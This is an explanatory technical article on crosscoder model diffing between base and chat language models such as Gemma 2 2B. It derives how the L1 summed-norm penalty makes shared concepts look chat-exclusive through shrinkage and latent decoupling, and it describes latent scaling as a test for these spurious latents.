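# Spurious Model-Exclusive Latents and Other Artifacts of Crosscoder Diffing

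## How a crosscoder compares two models

Model diffing is the study of how a neural network changes internally when its developers train it further. The network is usually a chat model. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of conversations until it follows instructions and holds a dialogue. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the first stage. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) infer from this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the changes should be limited in scope, and so may be easier to study than the whole model.

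A crosscoder is a tool for listing those changes. It is a dictionary of concepts trained on the internal states of both models at once, with a measure of how much each concept contributes to each model. Some concepts seem to belong only to the chat model. An auditor would read those first, because they look like what fine-tuning added. Many of them are false findings, since the base model has the concept too.

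### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely means anything on its own. Researchers' working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in this 2,304-dimensional space, and that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. This can work because only a few concepts are active on any one token.

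A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the packing. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each place in that list is a latent (a "feature" in many papers), and the number in it is the latent's activation on that token. The decoder has one direction for each latent, called its decoder vector. It multiplies each vector by the latent's activation and adds up the results to approximate the original activations. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many latents. When this works, a person can tell what concept a latent stands for by reading the passages where it is most active.

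Autoencoders trained separately on two models produce two dictionaries, whose entries then have to be matched. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (Anthropic, October 2024), avoids the matching by training a single dictionary on several sets of activations together. Much of the note is about following a concept through the layers of one model, but it also uses the same design to compare two models.

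### The encoder, the two decoders and the loss

The same text goes through the base model and the chat model, and the crosscoder takes the activations of both at the same layer, h_base and h_chat. For latent j the encoder computes one activation from the two together:

```
f_j = ReLU( e_j,base · h_base  +  e_j,chat · h_chat  +  b_j )
```

Here e_j,base and e_j,chat are the latent's encoder vectors, b_j is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The two decoders then rebuild each model's activations from the same set of f values (the c terms are constants):

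```
ĥ_base = Σ_j  f_j d_j,base  +  c_base
ĥ_chat = Σ_j  f_j d_j,chat  +  c_chat
```

Suppose a latent represents requests for harmful instructions and has an activation of 3 on some token. It adds three times d_j,base to the base reconstruction and three times d_j,chat to the chat reconstruction. Both models share this activation, so it cannot show which of them has the concept. Only the latent's decoder vectors differ between the models, so the comparison depends entirely on them.

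The training loss adds the squared reconstruction errors of the two models to a sparsity penalty, which a constant λ weights:

```
Loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖²  +  ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖²
       +  λ Σ_j  f_j ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )
```

The double bars denote length, or norm. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same loss, but with one error term and one decoder norm. The penalty must include the norm because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long, without becoming any sparser. With two models, the penalty starts as two sums, one of f_j‖d_j,base‖ and one of f_j‖d_j,chat‖. Since f_j is the same in both, it factors out and leaves the sum of the two norms in the bracket. A latent with activation 3 and decoder norms of 1.0 and 0.2 therefore adds λ × 3 × 1.2 = 3.6λ to the loss.

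Adding the norms was a choice. Lindsey and colleagues considered treating the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, √(‖d_j,base‖² + ‖d_j,chat‖²). They note that this gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and may be preferable where nobody is looking for model-specific concepts. For their own experiments they used the sum. A follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, is explicit about the effect: the summed penalty encourages latents with a substantial decoder vector in only one model, and the joint length does not. So the standard loss already leans towards the kind of latent that the analyst hopes to discover. (A later variant, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly.)

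### Two scores for the same pair of norms

Minder and colleagues compare a latent's two decoder norms with the relative norm difference:

```
Δnorm = ½ × ( 1 + ( ‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖ ) / max( ‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖ ) )
```

The score is 1 when the base decoder vector is zero, 0 when the chat decoder vector is zero, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. The paper classes a latent as chat-only if its score is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Latents with other scores get no label.

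The crosscoder can still use a "chat-only" latent to reconstruct the base model's activations, though less than it does for the chat model's. When the chat vector is longer, the formula simplifies to 1 − ½ × (base norm ÷ chat norm). A latent at exactly 0.9 therefore has a norm ratio of 0.2, meaning its base decoder vector is a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. If it adds a vector of length 10 to the chat reconstruction on some token, it adds one of length 2 to the base reconstruction on the same token.

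Other groups use a simpler score, the chat norm divided by the sum of both norms. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, plotted this one, and it remains in use: Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give it as their measure of exclusivity. The two scores agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 and nowhere else. For a latent with the longer vector on the chat side, the conversion is

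```
chat share = 1 / ( 3 − 2 × Δnorm )
```

and the latent that scored 0.9 above now scores 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. On the base side, where Δnorm is below 0.5, the chat share is 2Δnorm / (1 + 2Δnorm), so the base-only cut-off of 0.1 becomes 0.17.

Published cut-offs differ as well. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses Δnorm but sets its cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. It compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. A latent can therefore count as exclusive to the dense model even when its decoder vector for the mixture-of-experts model is 60 per cent as long as the one for the dense model. The table puts the upper cut-offs on one scale.

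| Shorter norm ÷ longer norm | Δnorm | Share of the summed norms | Where the line is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Exclusive latents in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues |
| 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 | Upper edge of "shared" in Kissane and colleagues |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | Dense-only latents in Chaudhari and colleagues |

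Anyone who borrows a threshold needs to check which score it applies to. A cut-off of 0.9 on the chat share admits only latents whose base norm is at most a ninth of the chat norm, whereas 0.9 on Δnorm admits latents whose base norm is up to a fifth of the chat norm. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction by putting the base norm in the numerator, so a chat-only latent scores near 0. Kassem and colleagues credit their formula to a note by Lindsey and colleagues, which Minder and colleagues also credit for Δnorm.

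None of these cut-offs requires a norm of exactly zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that a zero norm is "practically never observed" in standard crosscoders. They trained a standard crosscoder with BatchTopK on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures. Even among the 500 latents with the highest Llama share, the mean share was 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen norm about an eighth of the Llama norm.

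Both scores also depend on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are larger throughout, its decoder vectors have to be longer to reconstruct them, which moves the scores of concepts common to both models away from 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw this in Gemma, where the chat model has the larger activations and the whole histogram is shifted somewhat to the right. Kissane's released code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, rescales each model's activations separately before training so that their average length equals the square root of their dimension (48 for Gemma 2 2B). Anyone who analyses that crosscoder has to apply the same rescaling or fold it into the weights.

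### Three peaks in the histogram

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The relative norms, which can range from 0 to 1, fell into three obvious groups, with a large one of shared latents in the middle and a small one at each end. The outer groups each held between four and five thousand latents, or roughly half a per cent of the dictionary.

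Lindsey and colleagues proposed that the outer latents are concepts "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". A few examples fit this reading well. Some base-only latents, for instance, activated on the kind of human-assistant exchanges that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers said that they had cherry-picked the examples and that most model-exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, and they asked readers to treat the note like results shown at a lab meeting.

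In the middle group, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed in almost the same direction, which supports the view that the latent means the same thing in both models. But for a few thousand latents, the directions were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the chat model uses an existing concept in a new way. If so, some of the changes from fine-tuning are among the shared latents, where a search by norm alone would miss them.

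Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also saw the three peaks in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear three-peaked shape when they compared two models that they had trained independently from scratch, so not every crosscoder produces the pattern. Where the outer peaks do appear, they are weaker evidence of model-exclusive concepts than they seem, because a loss that favours one-sided decoder vectors could produce them from concepts that both models represent, but with different strengths.

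### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders could not inspect the first crosscoder. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released their crosscoder, which other researchers could then test. It has 16,384 latents and covers the middle layer. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots.

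Gemma's official chat template marks the start and end of every turn with special control tokens. Kissane and colleagues found that the template often breaks the base model, and giving it to the chat model alone would have meant feeding the two models different tokens. They therefore marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. They already suspected that some chat-specific latents fire mostly on the control tokens, and this dictionary cannot contain such latents.

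The average number of latents active per token (the L0) is 81, and the reconstruction accounts for about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. The same three groups appeared, but less evenly, with about 225 latents on the chat side and about 60 on the base side. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether Gemma or their training set-up caused the imbalance. Minder and colleagues, who later tested this crosscoder alongside their own, sorted the same 16,384 latents by Δnorm and counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared, with the remaining 1,369 falling between these groups. The two counts presumably differ because the teams used different cutoffs. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the small dictionary may explain why this crosscoder has so few chat-only latents.

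Interpreting the latents in an outer group takes a lot of judgement. Shared latent 15 is easy to interpret, since it fires at the end of acronyms in parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models. Latent 2325, on the chat side, seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies. Latent 12698, on the base side, seems to fire when the assistant begins its reply. Kissane and colleagues wondered whether fine-tuning has to delete and replace older representations of such exchanges. But the two latents fire close together in a conversation, so a reader could as easily suspect that both models represent whose turn it is and that the crosscoder has learned two latents for the same thing.

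*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a blog post by the 2025 paper's team, gives a simple argument for trusting the norms. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base reconstruction never needs it, so its latent's base decoder vector should have zero length. Reading a histogram requires the reverse inference, from a norm near zero to the absence of the concept. But the norm measures only what one latent adds to one reconstruction. Even with a norm of zero, the base model could still represent the concept, either in what other latents reconstruct or in the roughly one fifth of the variance that the Gemma crosscoder does not reconstruct.

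## How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

The crosscoder's loss can make a latent look chat-only in two ways, even when the base model represents the same concept. In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty drives the latent's base decoder vector to zero although the concept is present in the base model, which leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders*, found both problems by analysing the loss, and both can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

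### Complete shrinkage

Take one concept that has the same direction in both models. On a token where it is active, it contributes a vector of length a_base to the base model's activations and one of length a_chat to the chat model's. Call these lengths its strengths. One latent reconstructs the concept, and what it writes into each model is its activation times that model's decoder norm. With s_base and s_chat for those two products, the loss becomes

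```
Loss = (a_base − s_base)²  +  (a_chat − s_chat)²  +  λ ( s_base + s_chat )
```

No term contains both s_base and s_chat, so each has its own minimum. The derivative for either model is −2(a − s) + λ, which is zero at s = a − λ/2. Neither an activation nor a norm can be negative, so for a concept weaker than λ/2 the best available value is zero:

```
s = max( 0,  a − λ/2 )
```

Suppose λ is 0.4 and the concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. The formula subtracts 0.2 from each strength and sets negative results to zero, so the latent contributes 0.8 to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction. On the base side, any positive contribution would increase the L1 penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error. The latent's Δnorm is therefore exactly 1, the same as for a concept that is absent from the base model.

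| Strength written to the base model | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (the true strength) | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 |
| 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| 0 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |

A second latent just for the base model would not help, because it would incur the same penalty for the same small gain. The 0.15 therefore stays in the base model's reconstruction error, where the error ratio νε is meant to detect it.

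The floor at zero also helps to explain the outer peaks of the Δnorm histogram. If many concepts all have a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and base strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, they contain no natural group of exclusive concepts. Yet after the subtraction, the fifth of them with base strengths up to 0.2 all have a Δnorm of exactly 1 and form a spike. By their true strengths, 20 per cent of the concepts would reach the chat-only cut-off of 0.9, but after the subtraction 36 per cent do. Minder and colleagues conclude that the three-peaked histogram of the L1 crosscoder is an artifact of the loss and does not mark a meaningful distinction.

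The idea comes from work on autoencoders for a single model, where the same effect is called shrinkage or feature suppression. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a systematic underestimation of activations and attributes it to the L1 penalty. The algebra above applies unchanged to a single model, so a strong concept loses a small fraction of its strength and a weak one can disappear. When a crosscoder loses a concept only on the base side, the concept looks exclusive to the chat model, whereas in a single-model dictionary it would just be missing.

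### How weak the base concept has to be

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a blog post by Minder's team, makes the stronger claim that the penalty can drive the base decoder vector to exactly zero if a concept is "slightly more important in the chat model". The formula supports this only for faint concepts. With λ at 0.4 and a chat strength of 1.0, a base strength of 0.9 gives fitted values of 0.8 for chat and 0.7 for base, and a Δnorm of 0.56, well inside the shared range. The base vector reaches zero only if the base strength is 0.2 or less, which is at most a fifth of the chat strength.

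A latent need not reach zero to get the chat-only label, however. It needs a norm ratio of at most 0.2 after the subtraction, which works out as

```
a_base  ≤  0.2 × a_chat  +  0.4 × λ
```

The penalty contributes the last term, which is 0.16 when λ is 0.4. This value doesn't depend on the chat strength, so the term matters most for weak concepts.

| Chat strength | Fitted chat strength | Highest base strength still labelled chat-only | As a share of chat strength |
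|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 36% |
| 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.16 | 23% |

For strong concepts, the chat-only label means roughly what the cut-off is meant to ensure, a base strength of about a fifth of the chat strength. The word "slightly" is accurate only near the top of the table. A concept with strengths of 0.22 in the chat model and 0.19 in the base model differs by 14 per cent, but the penalty reduces these to 0.02 and 0, which gives a perfect chat-only score. However, that latent also writes very little into the chat model. In one place the paper describes the effect more carefully, as pressure on a decoder norm when the latent's contribution is "minimal".

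Real concepts vary in strength from token to token, while a decoder norm is a single number for all tokens. If the activations f_i are held fixed, the best base decoder vector is zero whenever

```
Σ_i  f_i a_base,i  /  Σ_i  f_i   ≤   λ/2
```

The left side is the average base strength over the tokens where the latent fires, weighted by its activation, so a concept can fall below the floor either because it is weak in the base model or because it is rare there. Suppose the latent fires equally strongly on 100 tokens, and the base model has the concept at a full strength of 1.0 on 15 of them and not at all on the rest. The average is 0.15, and the base vector again vanishes. However, a separate base latent that fires on just those 15 tokens would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. If training finds one, the concept moves from the base model's error into its reconstruction,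 and the artifact is then decoupling rather than shrinkage.

### Squared and unsquared error

The derivation uses squared error, as do the losses in Lindsey et al. and Mishra-Sharma et al. The formula in Minder et al. instead uses half the length of each error vector, without squaring, and calls the penalty weight μ. The half only rescales the weight. If the missing square is a slip of notation, the fitted strength is a − μ and nothing else changes.

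Taken literally, the unsquared error would instead give a loss of ½|a − s| + μs for one model if the concept were the only thing missing from the reconstruction. Each unit increase in s, up to the true strength a, would then reduce the error term by ½ and add μ to the penalty. With μ at about 0.04, the value used for Gemma, the best fit would be s = a, with no shrinkage.

But a crosscoder always gets other things wrong as well. Let R be the length of the rest of the error on that token, and assume that it lies at right angles to the concept. Then the cost is ½√(R² + (a − s)²) + μs, and the minimum is at

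```
s = max( 0,  a − 2μR / √(1 − 4μ²) )
```

With μ at 0.04 and R at 2, the amount subtracted is 0.16. The base strength of 0.15 again falls to zero, and the chat strength of 1.0 falls to 0.84. Complete shrinkage therefore happens with or without the square, but the height of the floor now rises and falls with the rest of the error.

This allows a rough estimate of the floor for Gemma. In the second pass over the training data μ was 0.041, and on held-out text the L1 crosscoder accounted for 83.6 per cent of the variance in the base model's activations. The typical error is therefore about 40 per cent as long as the activation vector, measured from the average activation, and the floor is about 8 per cent of the error's length. So a concept must contribute roughly 3 per cent of the length of the base activations to keep a nonzero base decoder norm. This is only an order of magnitude, because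 the estimate treats every token as average and every error as perpendicular, but a model that represents many concepts in each activation could easily have some below 3 per cent.

The squared and unsquared losses also respond differently to scale. If all activations become ten times larger, the floor under the squared loss stays at λ/2, so fewer concepts fall below it. Under the unsquared loss, the floor also grows tenfold, so the same concepts fall below it as before. This difference matters when one model has larger activations throughout, as the Gemma chat model does. Under the squared loss, the other model's concepts fall below the floor first, which produces extra chat-only latents unless the analyst rescales the activations. For the same reason, a penalty weight tuned for one loss has no particular meaning in the other.

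### Why the summed norm empties one side

Shrinkage of some kind would occur with any penalty on strength. What sends one decoder vector to zero while the other stays long is the decision to add the two norms. Write x for the base decoder norm and y for the chat decoder norm, with the latent's activation fixed at 1. The summed penalty is λ(x + y), and the alternative, the joint norm, is λ√(x² + y²). Their slopes in the x direction are

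```
summed norm:   λ
joint norm:    λ × x / √(x² + y²)
```

The summed penalty has the same slope in x however small x is, so it keeps pushing x down, while the slope of the joint norm decreases as x shrinks. The table gives both slopes, in units of λ, for a latent with a chat norm of 0.8.

| Base norm x | Summed norm | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
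| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Better reconstruction counteracts this push. As x increases from zero, the squared error initially falls at a rate of 2a_base. Under the summed penalty, a nonzero base vector lowers the loss only if 2a_base is greater than λ, the same threshold as before. Under the joint norm, any positive a_base is enough. Minder and colleagues compare the two functions using a heatmap with arrows for their gradients, and they add that the side that approaches zero is often the base decoder.

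The joint norm shrinks both sides of the latent by the same factor. With a base strength of 0.15, a chat strength of 1.0 and λ at 0.4, the factor is 0.80. The fitted values are 0.12 and 0.80, so their ratio is still 0.15. This latent would count as chat-only even without this shrinkage, with a Δnorm of 0.925. If the base strength is 0.3 instead, the joint norm gives a Δnorm of 0.85 and the latent gets no label, while the summed norm gives 0.94 and the latent is labeled chat-only.

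The constant push is useful when a concept exists only in the chat model. The tokens where the concept fires will still have something in common in the base model, and a least-squares fit will use that to give the latent a short base vector. The summed penalty shrinks this vector to zero. But it also shrinks a base strength of 0.15 to zero whether it comes from chance correlation or from the concept itself, so some shared concepts end up looking exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues go further and conclude that the crosscoder loss has no inductive bias that helps it learn better model-only latents.

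Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint norm yields no exclusive latents at all, so going back to it is not an obvious remedy. Their result does not follow from the one-concept model, where the joint norm also gives a base norm of zero when the base strength is exactly zero. One likely reason is that the joint norm favors merging latents. Two latents that each write a unit vector into a different model incur a total penalty of 2λ when they fire together, whereas a single latent that writes both vectors incurs only 1.41λ. The penalty is smaller even if the two vectors stand for different concepts that tend to occur on the same tokens, so an exclusive concept could share a latent with an unrelated concept in the base model.

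### Latent decoupling

The summed norm gives shared latents no such reduction in penalty, which makes decoupling possible. Suppose both models represent a concept with a strength of 3 on some token. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together.

| | One shared latent | Chat-only and base-only pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 and 3 |
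| Decoder norms (base, chat) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Strength written to base | 3 | 3 |
| Strength written to chat | 3 | 3 |
| Summed penalty | 3 × 2 × λ = 6λ | 3λ + 3λ = 6λ |
| Joint penalty | 3 × √2 × λ = 4.2λ | 3λ + 3λ = 6λ |
| Latents active | 1 | 2 |

The shared latent and the pair produce identical reconstructions and the same summed penalty, so the training loss is the same. An analyst who found the shared latent would report a concept common to both models, while one who found the pair would report that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another. The two solutions differ only in the number of active latents, which matters to a rule that limits L0 but doesn't change the L1 penalty.

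The blog post describes the two solutions as "mathematically equivalent", but the pair can also fit a concept whose relative strength in the two models varies between tokens. A pair can reproduce whatever a shared latent contributes with the same L1 penalty, so it is never worse if we ignore the extra dictionary space it uses. A shared latent has one activation per token and two fixed norms, so the ratio between its contributions to the two models is the same on every token. If a concept has strengths of 3 and 3 in the two models on one token, and 1 and 3 on another, no single latent fits both tokens exactly. The pair does, because one latent can match the concept's strength in the base model and the other its strength in the chat model.

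The pair has the disadvantage of taking up two places in the dictionary, and places are scarce in practice. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even their largest autoencoders are nowhere close to capturing everything a real model represents. A latent that serves both models also brings twice the net benefit of one that serves a single model. Training should therefore usually settle on shared latents for concepts that both models use in the same way, and it seems to. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, 53,569 of the 73,728 latents are shared, nearly three quarters.

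### Concepts that the two models use on different text

Scarcity has the opposite effect when the two models use the same concept on partly different text. Minder and colleagues work through this case in symbols, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose a concept has the same direction and a strength of 3 wherever it appears. It appears in both models on 60 tokens, in only the chat model on 20 others, and in only the base model on another 20.

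An analyst would want three latents here: a shared one for the 60 tokens where both models have the concept, a chat-only one for the 20 where only the chat model has it, and a base-only one for the 20 where only the base model has it. The crosscoder can instead use two, a chat-only latent that fires on all 80 tokens where the chat model has the concept and a base-only latent that fires on all 80 where the base model has it.

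| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent | 60 tokens × 6λ = 360λ | none |
| Chat-only latent | 20 tokens × 3λ = 60λ | 80 tokens × 3λ = 240λ |
| Base-only latent | 20 tokens × 3λ = 60λ | 80 tokens × 3λ = 240λ |
| Total penalty | 480λ | 480λ |
| Activations in total | 100 | 160 |

The solutions again have equal reconstruction and penalty, but now the misleading one uses one fewer latent. Its chat-only latent is partly accurate, because the base model lacks the concept on 20 of the 80 tokens, but the base model has it on the other 60. An analyst who reads the latent's top examples will see a coherent concept with a Δnorm of 1 and cannot tell from the norms on which tokens the base model also has the concept.

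The two-latent solution is also easier for the encoder to compute. A latent's activation is a weighted sum of the two models' activations, cut off at zero. One set of weights is enough to track the concept in one model. The ideal shared latent has to be active when the concept is present in both models and zero when it is present in only one, at every strength the concept can take, and no single weighted sum with a cut-off can do that. A fixed threshold can separate the cases if the strength is always 3, as in the example, but it distorts the activation when the strength varies. So a tie in the loss does not mean training is equally likely to reach either solution.

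Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in synthetic data. They generated activations for two imaginary models from a shared pool of concepts and gave each concept a probability of being active in both models at once, from 0, where it appeared in each model independently, to 1, where the models always used it together. The crosscoder represented low-probability concepts with matching exclusive latents for each model, even though both models had every concept. The researchers call this a crude mock-up of cases such as refusal, where a base model might represent an assistant declining a request and the fine-tuned model might have much the same concept but also activate it on the user's prompt. Fine-tuning often changes when a model uses a concept, so partial overlap may well be common in real comparisons.

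### Twin latents in Gemma

If decoupling happens in a real crosscoder, some chat-only latents should have a base-only twin with nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in their L1 crosscoder, which has 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents. They compared the chat decoder vector of every latent in the one group with the base decoder vector of every latent in the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They found 109 pairs with a similarity above 0.9. (The paper's main text speaks of pairs with a similarity of 1, but the appendix that reports the count uses 0.9.)

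Chance cannot account for these pairs, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. The crosscoder's shared latents are a better comparison, and 90 per cent of them have base and chat vectors with a similarity above 0.9. The latents in each pair match about as closely as the base and chat vectors of an ordinary shared latent, as we would expect if training had split a shared latent in two.

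The 109 pairs cover at most 3.4 per cent of the chat-only latents, which would be a minor problem on its own, but the search can find only the simplest form of decoupling. It can miss cases where three latents together write the concept into the base reconstruction, because none of them needs to point in the concept's direction. It also skips a single latent that writes the concept but has a moderate chat norm, because that latent is not base-only. Measuring every form of decoupling requires the whole base reconstruction, which the reconstruction ratio νr uses.

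Twins that fire on the same tokens suggest a split shared latent, while twins that fire on different tokens suggest that the two models use one direction in different contexts. Minder and colleagues separate these cases with an activation divergence score. For each pair, they take the highest activation that either latent reaches on the training data, with activations scaled by the sum of the latent's decoder norms. A latent's activation counts as high on a token if it exceeds 70 per cent of that maximum. The score is then

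```
             tokens where one twin is above 70% and the other below 30%
divergence = ----------------------------------------------------------
             tokens where at least one twin is above 70%
```

Suppose at least one twin is high on 100 tokens of held-out text. The other twin is below 30 per cent on 65 of these tokens, also high on 20, and in between on 15. The score is the fraction of these tokens on which one twin is high and the other is below 30 per cent, which here is 0.65. It ranges from 0, if this never happens, to 1, if it happens on every such token.

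By this measure, about 60 per cent of the pairs fire mainly in different contexts. The paper does not define "mainly", but it probably means a score above 0.5. Some pairs score close to 1 and almost never fire strongly together. Others overlap substantially, and these are the clearest cases of decoupling because two latents labelled as belonging to different models represent the same direction on many of the same tokens.

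The 60 per cent may be too high, because the score uses one maximum for both twins. Suppose the chat-only twin peaks at 10, and the base-only twin rises and falls exactly in step with it but peaks at 2.5. Whenever the chat-only twin is above 7, its partner is below 3, so the pair scores 1 although the two always fire together. A concept that is weaker in the base model would produce such a pair. Anyone who reuses the score should probably divide each latent's activations by its own maximum, which would avoid the problem. They should also apply the norm scaling throughout, since the printed formula applies it to the maximum but not to the individual activations it compares with the cut-offs.

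Minder and colleagues interpret the pairs with scores near 1 as concepts that both models encode in the same way but use differently. For such a pair, the chat-only label correctly describes where the chat model uses the direction, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the base model lacks the direction.

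## Testing a suspect latent with latent scaling

The search for twins cannot detect complete shrinkage. A more general test, latent scaling, compares the latent's direction with the base model's activations, regardless of how the crosscoder's base decoder represents them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, inspired by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey's work on feature suppression in sparse autoencoders. For each model, the test finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits that model's activations. If this multiple is nearly as large for the base model as for the chat model, the latent is spurious.

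### Fitting the scale

The basic test takes four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and collect their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the crosscoder's layer.
2. Run the crosscoder's encoder on each pair of activations to get the suspect latent's activation f_i on every token i.
3. Fit a scale β_base to the base activations and a scale β_chat to the chat activations. Both fits use the same f_i and the same direction, the latent's chat decoder vector d.
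4. Divide the base scale by the chat scale to get the scaling ratio, ν = β_base / β_chat.

The fit in step 3 is ordinary least squares with one unknown. Writing y_i for the activations of whichever model is under test, the best β minimises

```
Σ_i ‖ β f_i d − y_i ‖²  =  β² ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i²  −  2β Σ_i f_i (d · y_i)  +  Σ_i ‖y_i‖²
```

This is a quadratic in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the closed form:

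```
β  =  Σ_i f_i (d · y_i)  /  ( ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i² )
```

The product d · y_i measures how far the activations on token i extend in the latent's direction. Tokens where the latent is inactive have f_i = 0 and add nothing to either sum, so the result depends only on tokens where the latent fires.

The base fit uses the chat decoder vector because a chat-only latent's own base vector is too short to be useful. The analyst substitutes the chat vector and finds the length that best fits the base model. For a base-only latent, the procedure is the same, except that d is the base decoder vector and the ratio is β_chat / β_base.

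### Why the base scale alone is not enough

An earlier score used only the base fit. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a project page from the research training programme MATS, defines "base uselessness" as the negative logarithm of the base scale. Latents that scored above 4 seemed very interpretable. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 4 corresponds to a base scale of about 0.018.

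The same β_base can mean different things for different latents. Suppose two latents both have a β_base of 0.3, and so the same base uselessness. One has a β_chat of 1.0, so it is about a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The other has a β_chat of only 0.35, perhaps because other latents that fire on the same tokens partly cancel it. Its ratio of β_base to β_chat is 0.86, as we would expect for a shared concept.

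Dividing by the chat scale also removes errors that change both scales by the same factor. For example, the L1 penalty makes latent activations too small. If a concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.56 in the base model, but the latent's activation is only 0.8, the two scales are 1.25 and 0.70. Both are 25% too high, but their ratio is still 0.56.

The ratio does not correct for a difference in overall scale between the models. If the chat model's activations are 10 per cent larger throughout, a concept that both models share fully has a ratio of 0.91.

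### A worked example

Suppose a latent fires with an activation of 1 on 100 tokens and its chat decoder vector has length 1. The chat model has the concept at strength 1 on all 100 tokens. The base model has it at strength 0.8 on 70 of them and lacks it on the other 30. Then

```
β_chat  =  100 × 1 × 1.0 / 100  =  1.00
β_base  =   70 × 1 × 0.8 / 100  =  0.56
ν       =  0.56 / 1.00          =  0.56
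```

Even if this latent has a base decoder vector of length zero and a Δnorm of 1, more than half of what it contributes to the chat model is also in the base model.

The ratio depends on both how often and how strongly the base model has the concept. It would also be 0.56 if the base model had the concept at strength 0.56 on every token, or at full strength on 56 tokens and not at all on the other 44. In the first case fine-tuning has amplified a concept, and in the second it has extended the concept to new contexts. An analyst can tell these apart by plotting d · h_base for each token instead of relying on the sum.

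Tokens with strong activations also affect ν much more, because the denominator contains f_i squared. Suppose the latent has an activation of 10 on five tokens and 1 on the other 95, and the concept has the same strengths in the chat model. If the base model matches the chat model on the 95 weak tokens but lacks the concept on the five strong ones, ν is 95/595, or 0.16. The latent then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has the concept on 95 per cent of the tokens. If the base model has the concept only on the five strong tokens, ν is 0.84.

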